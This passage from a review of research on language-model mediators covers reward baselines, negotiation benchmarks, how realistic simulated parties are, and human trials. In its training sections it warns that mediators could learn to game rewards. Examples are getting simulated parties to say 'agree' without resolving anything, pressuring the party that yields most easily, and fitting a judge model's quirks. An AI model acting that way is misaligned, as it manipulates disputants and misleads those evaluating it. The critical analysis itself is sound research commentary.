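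The two sets of groups also took part in separate studies, and participants in the later study began with lower expectations of an AI facilitator. They rated it 0.30 points lower for making the discussion productive, but their lower expectations may explain much of that gap. A randomised comparison would have settled whether they do.

### People who are easy to please

Training can favour some people over others even when their scores are accurate. Suppose group P usually gives the model's answers 0.9 and group Q gives them 0.3. P then gives a new answer 0.8, and Q gives it 0.5.

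| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Usual score | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Score for this answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Difference from a shared baseline of 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Difference from the group's own baseline | −0.1 | +0.2 |

With the shared baseline, training encourages an answer that P likes less than usual and discourages one that Q likes more than usual. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, propose comparing each score with the group's own history. Their method, P-GRPO, keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each group and uses them to calculate the advantage:

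advantage = (score − group's usual score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The problem in the table arises with algorithms that pool scores from different people during training. Ordinary GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so if each prompt comes from one person, P's scores are never compared with Q's.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO is also unfair. They calculate that people who approve of 10 or 90 per cent of answers have an average effect of 0.6 on training, compared with 1.0 for people who approve of half. But the formula for their own method, P-GRPO, gives the same figures once its running averages settle. The methods differ when all the answers in a small batch get the same score. Someone who approves of one answer in ten will reject all eight answers in a batch 43 per cent of the time. GRPO gets no training signal from that batch, while P-GRPO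 scores all eight answers as slightly below that person's running average.

P-GRPO was tested on personalisation tasks such as predicting which of four films someone would watch next. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 71.9 to 75.7 per cent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

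The evidence for greater fairness is weak. A single running baseline for everyone gave a gap of 10.1 points, smaller than the gap with ten separate groups. Assigning people to groups at random should have much the same effect as a single baseline, yet it gave a gap of 18.4 points. The measure therefore seems too noisy for a fall of about one point to be meaningful.

Separate baselines also help less when everyone receives the same answer. If P and Q both rate one shared compromise, the differences in the table add up to +0.1 with either baseline. Dividing by each party's standard deviation can make the training signal worse. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for P's scores and 0.2 for Q's, P's loss of 0.1 counts as −2 and Q's gain of 0.2 counts as +1. The total is −1, so training discourages a compromise that helps Q twice as much as it hurts P.

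A group's usual score, such as Q's 0.3, reflects what the model has tended to give that group. That may be worse for the group than having no deal, so the usual score isn't its fallback value either.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid some of this by letting the model give different groups different answers, though that doesn't help when everyone needs the same answer. They prove a minimum level of average satisfaction for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the best single coffee for the worst-served group was 1.08 times as good as what their method gave it, compared with 1.28 times for a method that treated everyone alike.

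### When the parties and the judge are models

The two copies of Qwen had little to disagree about and reached agreement about 91 per cent of the time before any training. Even the hardest pair of personas, one wanting a perfectly orderly plan and the other an element of chaos, agreed in 82.5 per cent of training dialogues. When discussing the therapist's dilemma, the copies repeatedly praise each other's proposals but never address what happens if the client refuses to confess.

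The two personas also lost nothing by conceding, because the reward depended only on the final solution and not on whether either of them got what it wanted. Real parties care about their own share and may bluff to get more of it. Training a model only with a cooperative copy of itself gives it no incentive to learn to handle this behaviour.

Scoring a failure to agree as zero is also a problem, because it teaches the model that almost any agreement is better than none. In the flat dispute, Ruth did better by moving out than by accepting the halfway plan. Under this reward, talking her into the plan would have scored at least as well as letting her leave. If the simulated parties had their own fallback values, as the parties in the sports park game do, the program could reward a refusal when no acceptable deal exists.

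Training may also fit the model to the judge's idiosyncrasies. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rescore 100 dialogues that GPT-4o mini had scored during evaluation. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.24, although GPT-5.2 was very consistent with itself. GPT-5.2 gave an average of 3.58 to solutions that GPT-4o mini had scored 5, barely more than the 3.42 it gave to those GPT-4o mini had scored 4.

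The researchers point out that the averages rise in the right order. But GRPO compares individual dialogues, and the correlation is so low that it will often reinforce a dialogue that GPT-5.2 would have ranked lower. The trained model still won when GPT-5.2 was the judge, so it learned something that both judges favored. Whether people would like it is unknown because they weren't asked. Choi and colleagues found that models favored GPT-5's compromises far more than people did.

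GUIDE shows how a judge's bias can end up in what a system learns. The first version of its judge scored only 0.29 for agreement with people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The resulting rules included a requirement that the facilitator step in after a fixed number of turns, which none of the human raters had asked for. Liu and colleagues could spot the bias because the rules were in plain English, whereas in a model like Qwen it would have been hidden in the weights.

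Twenty people then rated 50 moments from the conversations, and the judge's instructions were rewritten in light of the disagreements. Under the new instructions, the judge first classifies the conversation, for example as productive, confused or stalled, and then decides whether the facilitator should speak. Its agreement with the majority of raters rose to 0.70, though this figure seems to come from the same 50 moments and may be too high. The raters agreed with one another only 47 per cent of the time, so there may often be no single right moment to step in.

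An obvious improvement for ProMediConv would be to reward the mediator for moving the parties towards acceptance. In a separate check, this measure correlated at 0.74 with eight experienced mediators' verdicts on whether a dispute had been resolved. But a language model decides which step each party has reached, partly by looking for words such as "agree". A mediator trained on that reward could learn to get simulated parties to say such words without settling their dispute.

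## Testing language models as mediators

Wei and colleagues scored their trained mediator on the same kind of simulated parties it had practised with. Other researchers have built tests that compare many models on the same disputes. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest of these tests, with 40 disputes in eight areas such as healthcare, business and international relations.

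### One dispute from start to score

The paper's example began with a web search. An OpenAI research agent looked for a real conflict over healthcare and returned a report on Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a Manhattan hospital whose owner wanted to close it after losing about $150 million a year. GPT-5.4 turned the report into a negotiation with fictional names. Regional Health Network wants to close Downtown General Hospital, and a state regulator has to approve the plan. They must settle four topics, each with a fixed list of options:

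- **Emergency care:** the options include a daytime and evening urgent care centre for two years and a 30-bed hospital for three.
- **Nearby hospitals:** the network could pay up to $70 million to help them take its patients, or nothing.
- **Jobs:** staff could get the legal minimum severance, or 85 per cent of them could get a guaranteed job at the same pay or better.
- **Accountability:** the network cut services too early. It could apologise publicly, accept outside monitoring or just promise to follow the rules.

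DeepSeek-V3.2 plays both parties. Each party has a private profile with its goal, its fallback, its stance on every topic, and 100 points divided among the topics by importance. Each is instructed to get the best outcome for itself without stating its priorities directly. The mediator sees the background, the topics and the conversation but neither profile, so it has to infer each party's preferences.

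At every turn, the mediator decides whether to speak and, if so, writes one message. Its instructions are to stay silent if the talks are going well or it is unsure, and to step in if the talks have stalled, tension is rising or somebody is confused. The talks end when both parties declare agreement, when one declares an impasse, or after 100 turns. To make sure the disputes needed a mediator, Yun and colleagues ran each candidate dispute three times without one and kept it only if all three runs failed.

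A judge model, also DeepSeek-V3.2, then reads the whole conversation once for each topic. It finds the turns where the parties discussed that topic or changed their position on it, and rates their agreement on a scale from 1 to 5 at each of those turns. At all other turns the previous rating stays the same, so an argument about jobs can't change the rating for emergency care. The program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them across the four topics. The ratings in this table are invented.

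| Point in the talks | Emergency care | Nearby hospitals | Jobs | Accountability | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.500 |
| Turn 21: network refuses to apologise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Turn 28: five turns after the mediator speaks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.563 |
| End of the talks | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.688 |
| End of a run without a mediator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.500 |

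The mediator gets three scores. Timeliness depends on how soon it speaks after the consensus score drops by at least 0.1, and ranges from 100 if it speaks at once to 0 if it says nothing for ten turns. Here the mediator spoke at turn 23, two turns after the drop, which earns 80. Effectiveness is the percentage of the gap to full agreement that closes within five turns of the mediator's message. The gap was 0.625 and the consensus score rose by 0.188, so effectiveness is 30.

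The main measure is consensus gain, which compares the end of the talks with the end of a run without a mediator:

consensus gain = 100 × (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without)

In the example, this is 100 × 0.188 / 0.5, or about 38. The gain is negative if the parties end up further apart than they did without a mediator.

To check the judge, two people rated 1,844 short exchanges from 144 conversations. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.82. The method from an earlier test, ProMediate, which rates every topic at every turn, reached only 0.37. The two raters, whom the paper calls experts, were graduate students working under a researcher with training in negotiation. They followed the judge's rule of keeping the last rating when a topic didn't come up, which favours SoCRATES in this comparison. The rule can't explain the whole difference, because untrained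 raters who did the same task reached only 0.33.

### What eight models achieved

Each model mediated all 40 disputes under 15 conditions. The last column shows the median gain from three runs in which Yun and colleagues left the disputes unaltered.

| Mediator | Turns on which it spoke (%) | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Gain, all conditions | Gain, unaltered disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6 | 79.9 | 24.6 | **34.4** | 48.4 |
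| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 22.6 | 80.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1 | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8 | 76.4 | 24.6 | 30.7 | **55.8** |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16.4 | 79.0 | 18.1 | 21.0 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 14.6 | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 | 35.4 |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 32.3 | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1 | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 40.3 |

The best of the eight models closed about a third of the gap to full agreement. The OpenAI and Google models were small versions, although Yun and colleagues call all eight "frontier" models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and a current flagship model might do much better.

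Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B spoke most often and had the best timeliness scores but the lowest gains. A mediator that speaks on almost a third of turns will usually happen to speak soon after a drop, so the timeliness score mostly reflects how often a mediator speaks.

The average gain ranged from 41.3 in disputes over transactions to 16.6 in disputes within an organisation. Rankings within a single area are much less reliable than the overall ranking because each area has only five disputes. In healthcare, Qwen3-30B did best and GPT-5.4-mini came second to last, almost the reverse of their overall positions.

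### How the conditions changed the results

The 15 conditions are the unaltered disputes and 14 variations along five axes. Each variation changes one thing, so a lower score should point to a particular weakness.

| Axis | Variations | Effect on consensus gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The parties compete, avoid the conflict or accommodate each other | Falls of 19 to 64 points with competing parties and 14 to 67 with accommodating ones |
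| Number of parties | A third party joins | GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost far more than Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B |
| History | The background is five times as long | A larger fall than for culture |
| Emotion | Both parties are calm, one is volatile, or both are | Several models held steady with two calm parties, and all did worse with two volatile ones |
| Culture | American, Chinese and Korean parties in six pairings | The smallest falls, which grew with distance from American norms |

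The best time to speak also varied with the dispute. When the parties were competing or volatile, messages helped most early on, before positions hardened. In disputes with a third party or a long history, they helped more towards the end, when a summary was useful.

The mediators' surprisingly poor results with accommodating parties may be partly due to the formula, because such parties may nearly agree without help. If they reach 0.9 alone and 0.85 with a mediator, the gain is −50, whereas an equal drop from 0.3 to 0.25 gives −7. If they reach full agreement alone, the mediator can't score above zero.

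The selection of disputes may also exaggerate the falls. A dispute that settles without a mediator 30 per cent of the time still has a 34 per cent chance of failing three times in a row and being included in the test. If it then settles with a mediator present, that may be luck, but it counts as the mediator's success. The paper appears to have used those failed runs as the baseline for the unaltered disputes. The altered versions had new baseline runs, which did not have to fail, so lower gains on them don't necessarily mean that the mediators did worse.

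The cultural results need particular care. A "Korean" party is DeepSeek-V3.2 speaking English, given a paragraph that summarises Korea's average scores on six cultural dimensions, so the results show how a mediator handles a national stereotype more than how it handles a person from Korea.

The main patterns seem fairly robust. When Qwen3-235B played the parties for three of the mediators, the gains changed, but each mediator kept roughly the same strengths and weaknesses. Using Qwen3-235B as the judge raised the average gain only from 25.9 to 26.5.

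### A socially informed mediator

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) compared two ways of instructing a mediator. The generic mediator had simple prompts about when and how to speak. The "socially intelligent" mediator looked for clashing perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and communication failures. If it judged a problem urgent enough to speak about, it drafted three strategies and used the one it rated highest.

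ProMediate uses six teaching cases from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, with three to six parties each. In one, an airline and an engine maker renegotiate a billion-dollar contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, and whichever party had the strongest motivation to speak went next.

ProMediate also measures consensus differently from SoCRATES. After each turn, GPT-4.1 infers every party's attitude to every topic from what they have said. It then scores each pair of parties from 0 to 1 on shared goals, common understanding, agreement on terms, tone and willingness to compromise, and shared decision making. The program averages these scores, and the change in consensus is the average over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. In the team's own check, people judged which of two excerpts showed more consensus, and they agreed with the measure 91 per cent of the time.

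The table shows this change in percentage points, with GPT-4.1 as the mediator. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations.

| Parties' behaviour | No mediator | Generic | Socially intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No set behaviour | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing (the "hard" setting) | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The main result of *ProMediate*, repeated in its 2026 version, is that the socially intelligent mediator averaged 10.65 with competing parties, against 7.01 for the generic one. The socially intelligent mediator also beat having no mediator by about 4 points, while the generic one made almost no difference. But the socially intelligent mediator had an equally large advantage with accommodating parties, so the results don't show that its skills matter most in hard disputes. With parties who avoided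 conflict, both mediators did worse than having no mediator. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, and a few unusual conversations could account for differences of this size.

GPT-4.1 also rated how skilfully the mediator handled each kind of problem, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how fast consensus improved after a message. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues suggest that good mediation may bring out hidden disagreements first, which temporarily lowers consensus. That is plausible, but the ratings may also be poor. In the one case where the team compared models, GPT-4.1 gave its own mediation 4.8 out of 5 and o4-mini's 3.9, although o4-mini's talks made slightly more progress.

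### Choosing the moment in cultural conflicts

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies disputes in which the speakers' cultures lead them to judge the same thing differently. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. The mediator points out that they both value a pleasant place to live.

GPT-4o mini generated 1,661 such dialogues. Two copies of the model chatted about neutral topics until the program told them, at a random turn, to start the conflict. Six models then read ten-turn dialogues and had to name the turn at which a mediator should speak. The correct answer was the turn where the conflict began.

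| Model | Correct turn (%) | Too early (%) | Correct after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8 | 64.2 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3 | 66.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7 | 12.6 | 98.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0 | 66.0 | 96.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7 | 84.3 | – |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3 | 79.9 | 91.8 |

The models chose the correct turn about 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing among the six possible turns. Asking them to reason step by step made five of the six models less accurate. They seem to have favoured early turns whatever the speakers were saying, since the turns that most of them chose contained fewer signs of conflict than the rest of the dialogue. Speaking early might still be sensible for a model that could predict conflict.

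Fine-tuning almost eliminated this problem in the three small models that Lee and colleagues trained. But the same program generated the training and test dialogues, so the models may have partly learned to spot where it inserts a conflict. The six models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may not need this training.

To measure the effect of a mediator's message, Lee and colleagues use a six-stage scale of attitudes to cultural difference:

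1. Denial: not noticing the difference.
2. Defence: treating it as a threat.
3. Minimisation: assuming everyone is basically the same.
4. Acceptance: seeing the other view as equally valid.
5. Adaptation: taking the other perspective when communicating.
6. Integration: making several perspectives one's own.

A judge model assigns a stage to each of the speaker's turns after the message. Progress at each turn is the number of stages gained since just before the message, and the trajectory score is the area under the line of progress, with the remaining dialogue scaled to length 1. Suppose two speakers start at defence and each have four more turns. The first speaker's progress is 1, 2, 2 and 2 stages, which gives an area of 1.5. The second speaker's is 0, 0, 0 and 2, which gives an area of 0.25. Both end at acceptance, but the first scores much higher because they got there sooner and stayed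 there.

Without special guidance, the six models scored between 0.68 and 1.44 when they spoke at the correct turn. Descriptions of the stages and matching strategies raised the scores slightly, to between 0.74 and 1.54.

The measure can also reward a mediator for speaking too early, because the program then never starts the conflict and the speakers' friendly conversation counts as progress. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.99 when it spoke at the wrong time and 0.66 when it spoke at the right time. After fine-tuning, its score for well-timed messages rose to 0.81, but its overall score fell from 0.91 to 0.82 because it had stopped interrupting early.

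### Do simulated parties behave like people?

All three tests use language models as the parties, so their results apply to people only if the models resist and concede as people do. The checks on this were limited. For SoCRATES, people compared pairs of conversations and identified the party with the more volatile setting 87 per cent of the time. This shows that the setting has a recognisable effect, but not that real disputants behave that way. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) notes that nobody has rigorously validated models' behaviour in emotionally charged situations.

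Some evidence suggests that simulated people are too easy to win over. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A model read part of each conversation and wrote the customer's next message. Customers who did not buy had resisted in 25.1 per cent of their real messages, but the model made them resist in only 13.5 per cent. It imitated the eventual buyers almost perfectly. Telling the model that customers could be bored or impatient mostly made the simulated buyers less keen and did not correct the difference between the two groups.

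Simulated disputants may also be too polite. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had legal experts compare simulated and human mediations of the same 20 disputes. The experts thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively in ten disputes and the human parties in one. They rated the simulated parties better at avoiding offensive language in six disputes and the human parties better in one.

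But the bias depends on the model. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) had four models role-play a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a basketball jersey. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53 per cent of disputes. People in the same role-play walk away about 20 per cent of the time, according to *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026). The models also expressed more anger than people did.

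Newer models can object too often when they simulate people. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had models write the user's reply in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had challenged something the user believed. Real users pushed back about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27 per cent of the time, but did so equally often when the assistant had agreed with the user. Its objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A hospital network simulated this way might concede a point because the regulator had the better argument, whereas a real one would protect its budget.

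These were chat users and customers, not people in mediation, so the size of the bias in a dispute is unknown. Comparing mediators on the same simulated parties is still useful, but a gain of 34 per cent may not hold with people.

### Who gave way?

Even if the parties were perfectly realistic, a consensus score wouldn't show whether a settlement was fair. Suppose the hospital network gives 40 of its points to payments for nearby hospitals, 30 to jobs, 20 to emergency care and 10 to accountability. The regulator gives 50 to emergency care, 20 each to the payments and accountability, and 10 to jobs. In this table, a party gets a topic's points if it gets its way on that topic.

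| Settlement | Network's points | Regulator's points | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network gets its way on everything | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| The regulator gets its way on emergency care and accountability, and the network on the rest | 70 | 70 | 1 |

Both settlements get full marks, although one is a surrender and the other a trade like the one Ruth and Dan made. SoCRATES gives the parties weights and fallbacks but uses neither in its scores. If Yun and colleagues also gave each option a value for each party, they could report what each side gained over its fallback, as the sports park game allows. Hale and Gratch already score each side separately in their trial with human sellers. In trials where people can refuse a proposal, such as the one in Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), the parties can protect themselves from a bad deal.

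CC-Mediation's trajectory score has a similar weakness. It follows only one speaker, so it would be just as high if Ryan came to accept Mia's view while she still dismissed his. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker who sounds accepting may only be saving face or avoiding an argument. Chen, Li and colleagues partly address this by asking the simulated parties whether they accept the solution and, separately, how satisfied they are with it. They report a pattern they call "surface-level consensus".

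None of these measures covers people outside the talks. In the real hospital dispute, unions represented several thousand staff, and a local coalition spoke for patients. The standard version of the simulation has only the network and the regulator, who could reach full consensus by agreeing to minimum severance for everyone.

These gaps would matter more if developers trained mediators on the scores. The blog post *Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate* recommends using ProMediate's measures as rewards. A mediator trained that way could learn to pressure whichever party gives in most easily, because that would often be the quickest way to raise the score.

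## AI intermediaries between real people

Simulated parties can't show whether people would accept what a mediator proposes. In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko tested this with people who negotiated the sale of a web domain, and they published the experiment that December. They brought in an AI only after the negotiators had made a deal.

### Improving a deal after it is made

Howard Raiffa of Harvard Business School proposed this idea, the "post-settlement settlement", in 1985. Once the parties have agreed, a neutral expert talks to each of them privately and suggests a better deal. If either side refuses, the original deal stands, so it becomes the new fallback for both. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a simpler version in which the parties ask each other whether they could improve the agreement.

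People may share more after they reach a deal because keeping secrets no longer helps them bargain. A buyer who urgently needs a domain name for a product launch will hide the deadline while haggling, since the seller could hold out for more money. Once they have settled the price, the buyer can mention the deadline and ask for a quick transfer.

Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment that supports Raiffa against a possible objection, that the extra step is just another negotiation in which people have the same reasons to keep quiet. Suppliers knew which location for a project the buyer would value most, and that location was also the cheapest for them. Only 42 per cent of bidders recommended it before the auction, when competition could have forced them to pass the saving on to the buyer, but 94 per cent of winners recommended it afterwards.

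Few pairs improved their deals in earlier trials of post-settlement software. In a 1997 study, 14 pairs reached the post-settlement step with a deal that they could have improved, and three improved it. In a 2016 study, 21 of 163 such pairs did. The software relied on preferences that people had entered before negotiating, which could be out of date by the end. To improve a deal, people also had to resume bargaining with each other, which some disliked.

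### The web domain experiment

Yang and Nyarko recruited 344 adults in the United States and put them in pairs. One person played a geography teacher who had bought a domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. Everyone earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, depending on how good the whole agreement was for them. Both partners could earn the full bonus, since they weren't competing for it.

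The control pairs kept whatever deal they made. The others went through four more steps:

1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, interviews each person separately for three minutes. It has read the deal and the negotiation but not the person's role instructions, so it has to ask about their situation.
2. After inviting them to share some background, it suggests terms that might interest them.
3. Another GPT-4.1 agent reads the deal and both interviews, and drafts a replacement.
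4. Each person sees the two deals side by side and privately accepts or rejects the new one. It takes effect only if both accept.

This procedure can't help people who fail to agree in the first place, which happened in 11 of the 172 pairs. With the AI, 75 pairs made a deal and finished the study. Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of these (87 per cent), only one person accepted it in nine, and neither did in one.

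| Average rating (1 to 7) | Control | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| Agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| Other side seems satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

The first four differences are statistically significant. For satisfaction with the agreement, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.11.

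The AI's proposals kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and added other terms. Of these proposals, 70 covered the closing date or payment, and 65 covered the transfer and its fees. Only 20 of the 158 deals that pairs had made on their own included other terms, and most of those restated the price or who would own the domain.

### How much did the AI add?

The control pairs had no second step. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of an interview or from receiving an offer presented as a "win-win". The other pairs had also read before negotiating that an AI would look for such improvements, which could have raised their expectations or led them to leave the details for later.

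The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole extra step, and the AI's skill at finding out what people want may explain only part of that effect. Any standard contract for selling a domain would cover many of the added terms. A template with blanks for the closing date, payment method and fees might have pleased people almost as much. A fairer test would give one group such a template and another group a proposal from a model that had read the deal but interviewed nobody.

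The interviews suggest that the AI often asked about the wrong things. Yang and Nyarko used GPT-5.5 to code what people said they wanted. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a clear or mixed position wanted it, so the interviewer probably raised it with many people who didn't care. The domain's reputation and technical condition came up in only seven interviews, and all seven people wanted assurances about them.

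The acceptance rate is still good evidence that people liked the proposals, because either person could refuse and keep the original deal. Yang and Nyarko also treat acceptance as a sign of a Pareto improvement. But people can misjudge a contract they have just read. The instructions also said that the bonus depended on "price and other terms", so some participants may have accepted a longer deal because it looked more likely to earn them money. The study reports no independent score of what each deal was worth.

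Yang and Nyarko combine buyers' and sellers' answers, so it is also unknown whether the two sides gained equally. The price hardly ever changed, so neither side gained at the other's expense there, but somebody has to pay the transfer fees and do the work. The right to refuse protects people from a loss they notice but doesn't guarantee them an equal share. If a deal worth 5 points to each side becomes one worth 6 to the buyer and 9 to the seller, both should accept it. The higher fairness ratings don't show that the gains were equal, since neither person knew what the deal was worth to the other. Separate results for buyers and sellers would help, including which side refused in the nine split pairs.

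### AI and human mediators in a dispute

In a September 2026 study of the basketball jersey dispute, Hale and Gratch tested mediators during an argument instead of after it. The buyer wants a refund and thinks the seller sent the wrong jersey, while the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has left the other a bad review, and they have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

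The sellers were 164 people recruited online, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were other online workers with brief instructions, so the study didn't compare the AI with professional mediators. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini decided after each message whether to step in, and GPT-5 wrote the mediator's messages.

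Each side spread 100 points across the issues, and both kinds of mediator could see the allocations. The experiment therefore tested how well mediators use people's preferences, not how well they infer them.

Hale and Gratch also measured how much room each dispute left for trades, using 1 minus the cosine between the two sides' sets of points. This measure is 0 when both sides have the same priorities and rises as their priorities diverge. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund and between 13 and 16 to each other issue. Against a seller with the average weights, who also cares most about the refund, this measure is only about 0.08.

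If a seller instead gives 70 points to getting the buyer's bad review removed and 10 to each of the other issues, the potential is 0.59. A full refund in return for removing the review would earn the buyer 57 points and the seller 70 from those two issues alone.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walkout (%) | Chances to speak used to suggest a trade (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3 | 38 |
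| Human | 50 | 58.0 | 7 |
| None | 59 | 54.2 | – |

The differences in walkout rates could easily be due to chance. All three rates are far above the roughly 20 per cent for two people in this role-play, perhaps because GPT-4o, as the buyer, was hard to bargain with.

The AI's advantage over the human mediators grew with the potential for trades. For each standard deviation of extra potential, the AI's advantage in the seller's points grew by 0.39 standard deviations, which is statistically significant (p = 0.04). For the buyer's points, it grew by 0.27, which could be chance (p = 0.16). For the two sides' combined points, it grew by 0.37, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The estimates for buyer and seller are too close to show that the AI favoured the seller.

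This analysis left out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI created more value than having no mediator. Because a walkout counted as zero points for both sides, the extra points may reflect more agreements, better agreements or both.

The AI and human mediators differed much more clearly in how often they suggested trades. One AI message proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and that both sides update their reviews. One human mediator wrote that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises", which leaves the parties to find the trade themselves. A trained mediator with the same list of priorities would probably have been more specific.

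Negative emotion in what the sellers wrote also fell slightly after the AI's messages, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not change significantly after the human mediators' messages. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58 for anger but at almost zero for fear.

### Preparing people before they meet

A mediator can also talk to each party before they meet, to find out what they want and prepare them. This is called pre-mediation, and mediators often skip it. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent had no substantial contact with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61 per cent had none in family cases.

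Their automated version, tested on the flat dispute, uses four GPT-4o modules. One predicts the person's priorities, mood and attitude to the talks, and another uses those predictions to talk with them. A third module, the critic, approves or rejects each message before the person sees it. The last writes a report for the human mediator who will run the meeting.

Twenty students talked to this system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

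| Rating (1 to 5) | AI: before → after | Human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 → 3.47* | 3.09 → 3.73* |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 → 4.07* | 3.18 → 3.91* |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 → 3.87 | 2.91 → 3.82* |
| Ready to stay true to their principles | 3.60 → 4.07* | 4.09 → 4.27 |
| Ready to handle frustration | 3.13 → 3.73* | 2.91 → 3.36 |

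Bergen and Kraus conclude that the two were broadly comparable, but the study is too small to rule out sizeable differences. The groups may also have been smaller than 20 and 18 people. If each person gave one whole-number answer per rating, groups of those sizes couldn't produce these averages, but groups of 15 and 11 could.

The prediction module estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the mediators. Neither the AI nor the mediators made students feel significantly more ready to understand the other roommates. The roommates were fictional and no negotiation followed, so nobody knows whether the preparation would have led to a better agreement.

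Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, did let people talk to each other after preparing. They put 1,173 people in the US into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, each group's members spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

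- **AI reflection:** chatting with Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, about their own view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might argue.
- **Written reflection:** answering the same questions on their own.
- **No reflection:** watching an unrelated video.

The groups then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with no AI present. Li and colleagues scored the messages with an established index of discussion quality, whose criteria include giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus. Groups that had used the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. An effect of 0.31 means that about 62 per cent of the AI groups scored higher than the median video group.

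The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the advantage over the video was 0.38. In groups whose members were all on the same side of the issue, all three activities led to similar discussions. Written reflection didn't detectably improve discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

Gemma both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, which is a weakness because seven minutes with Gemma may have taught people to write messages that it rates highly. Li and colleagues report that Gemma's scores agreed well with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and of people who checked 108 messages, so this is less likely to explain the whole effect.

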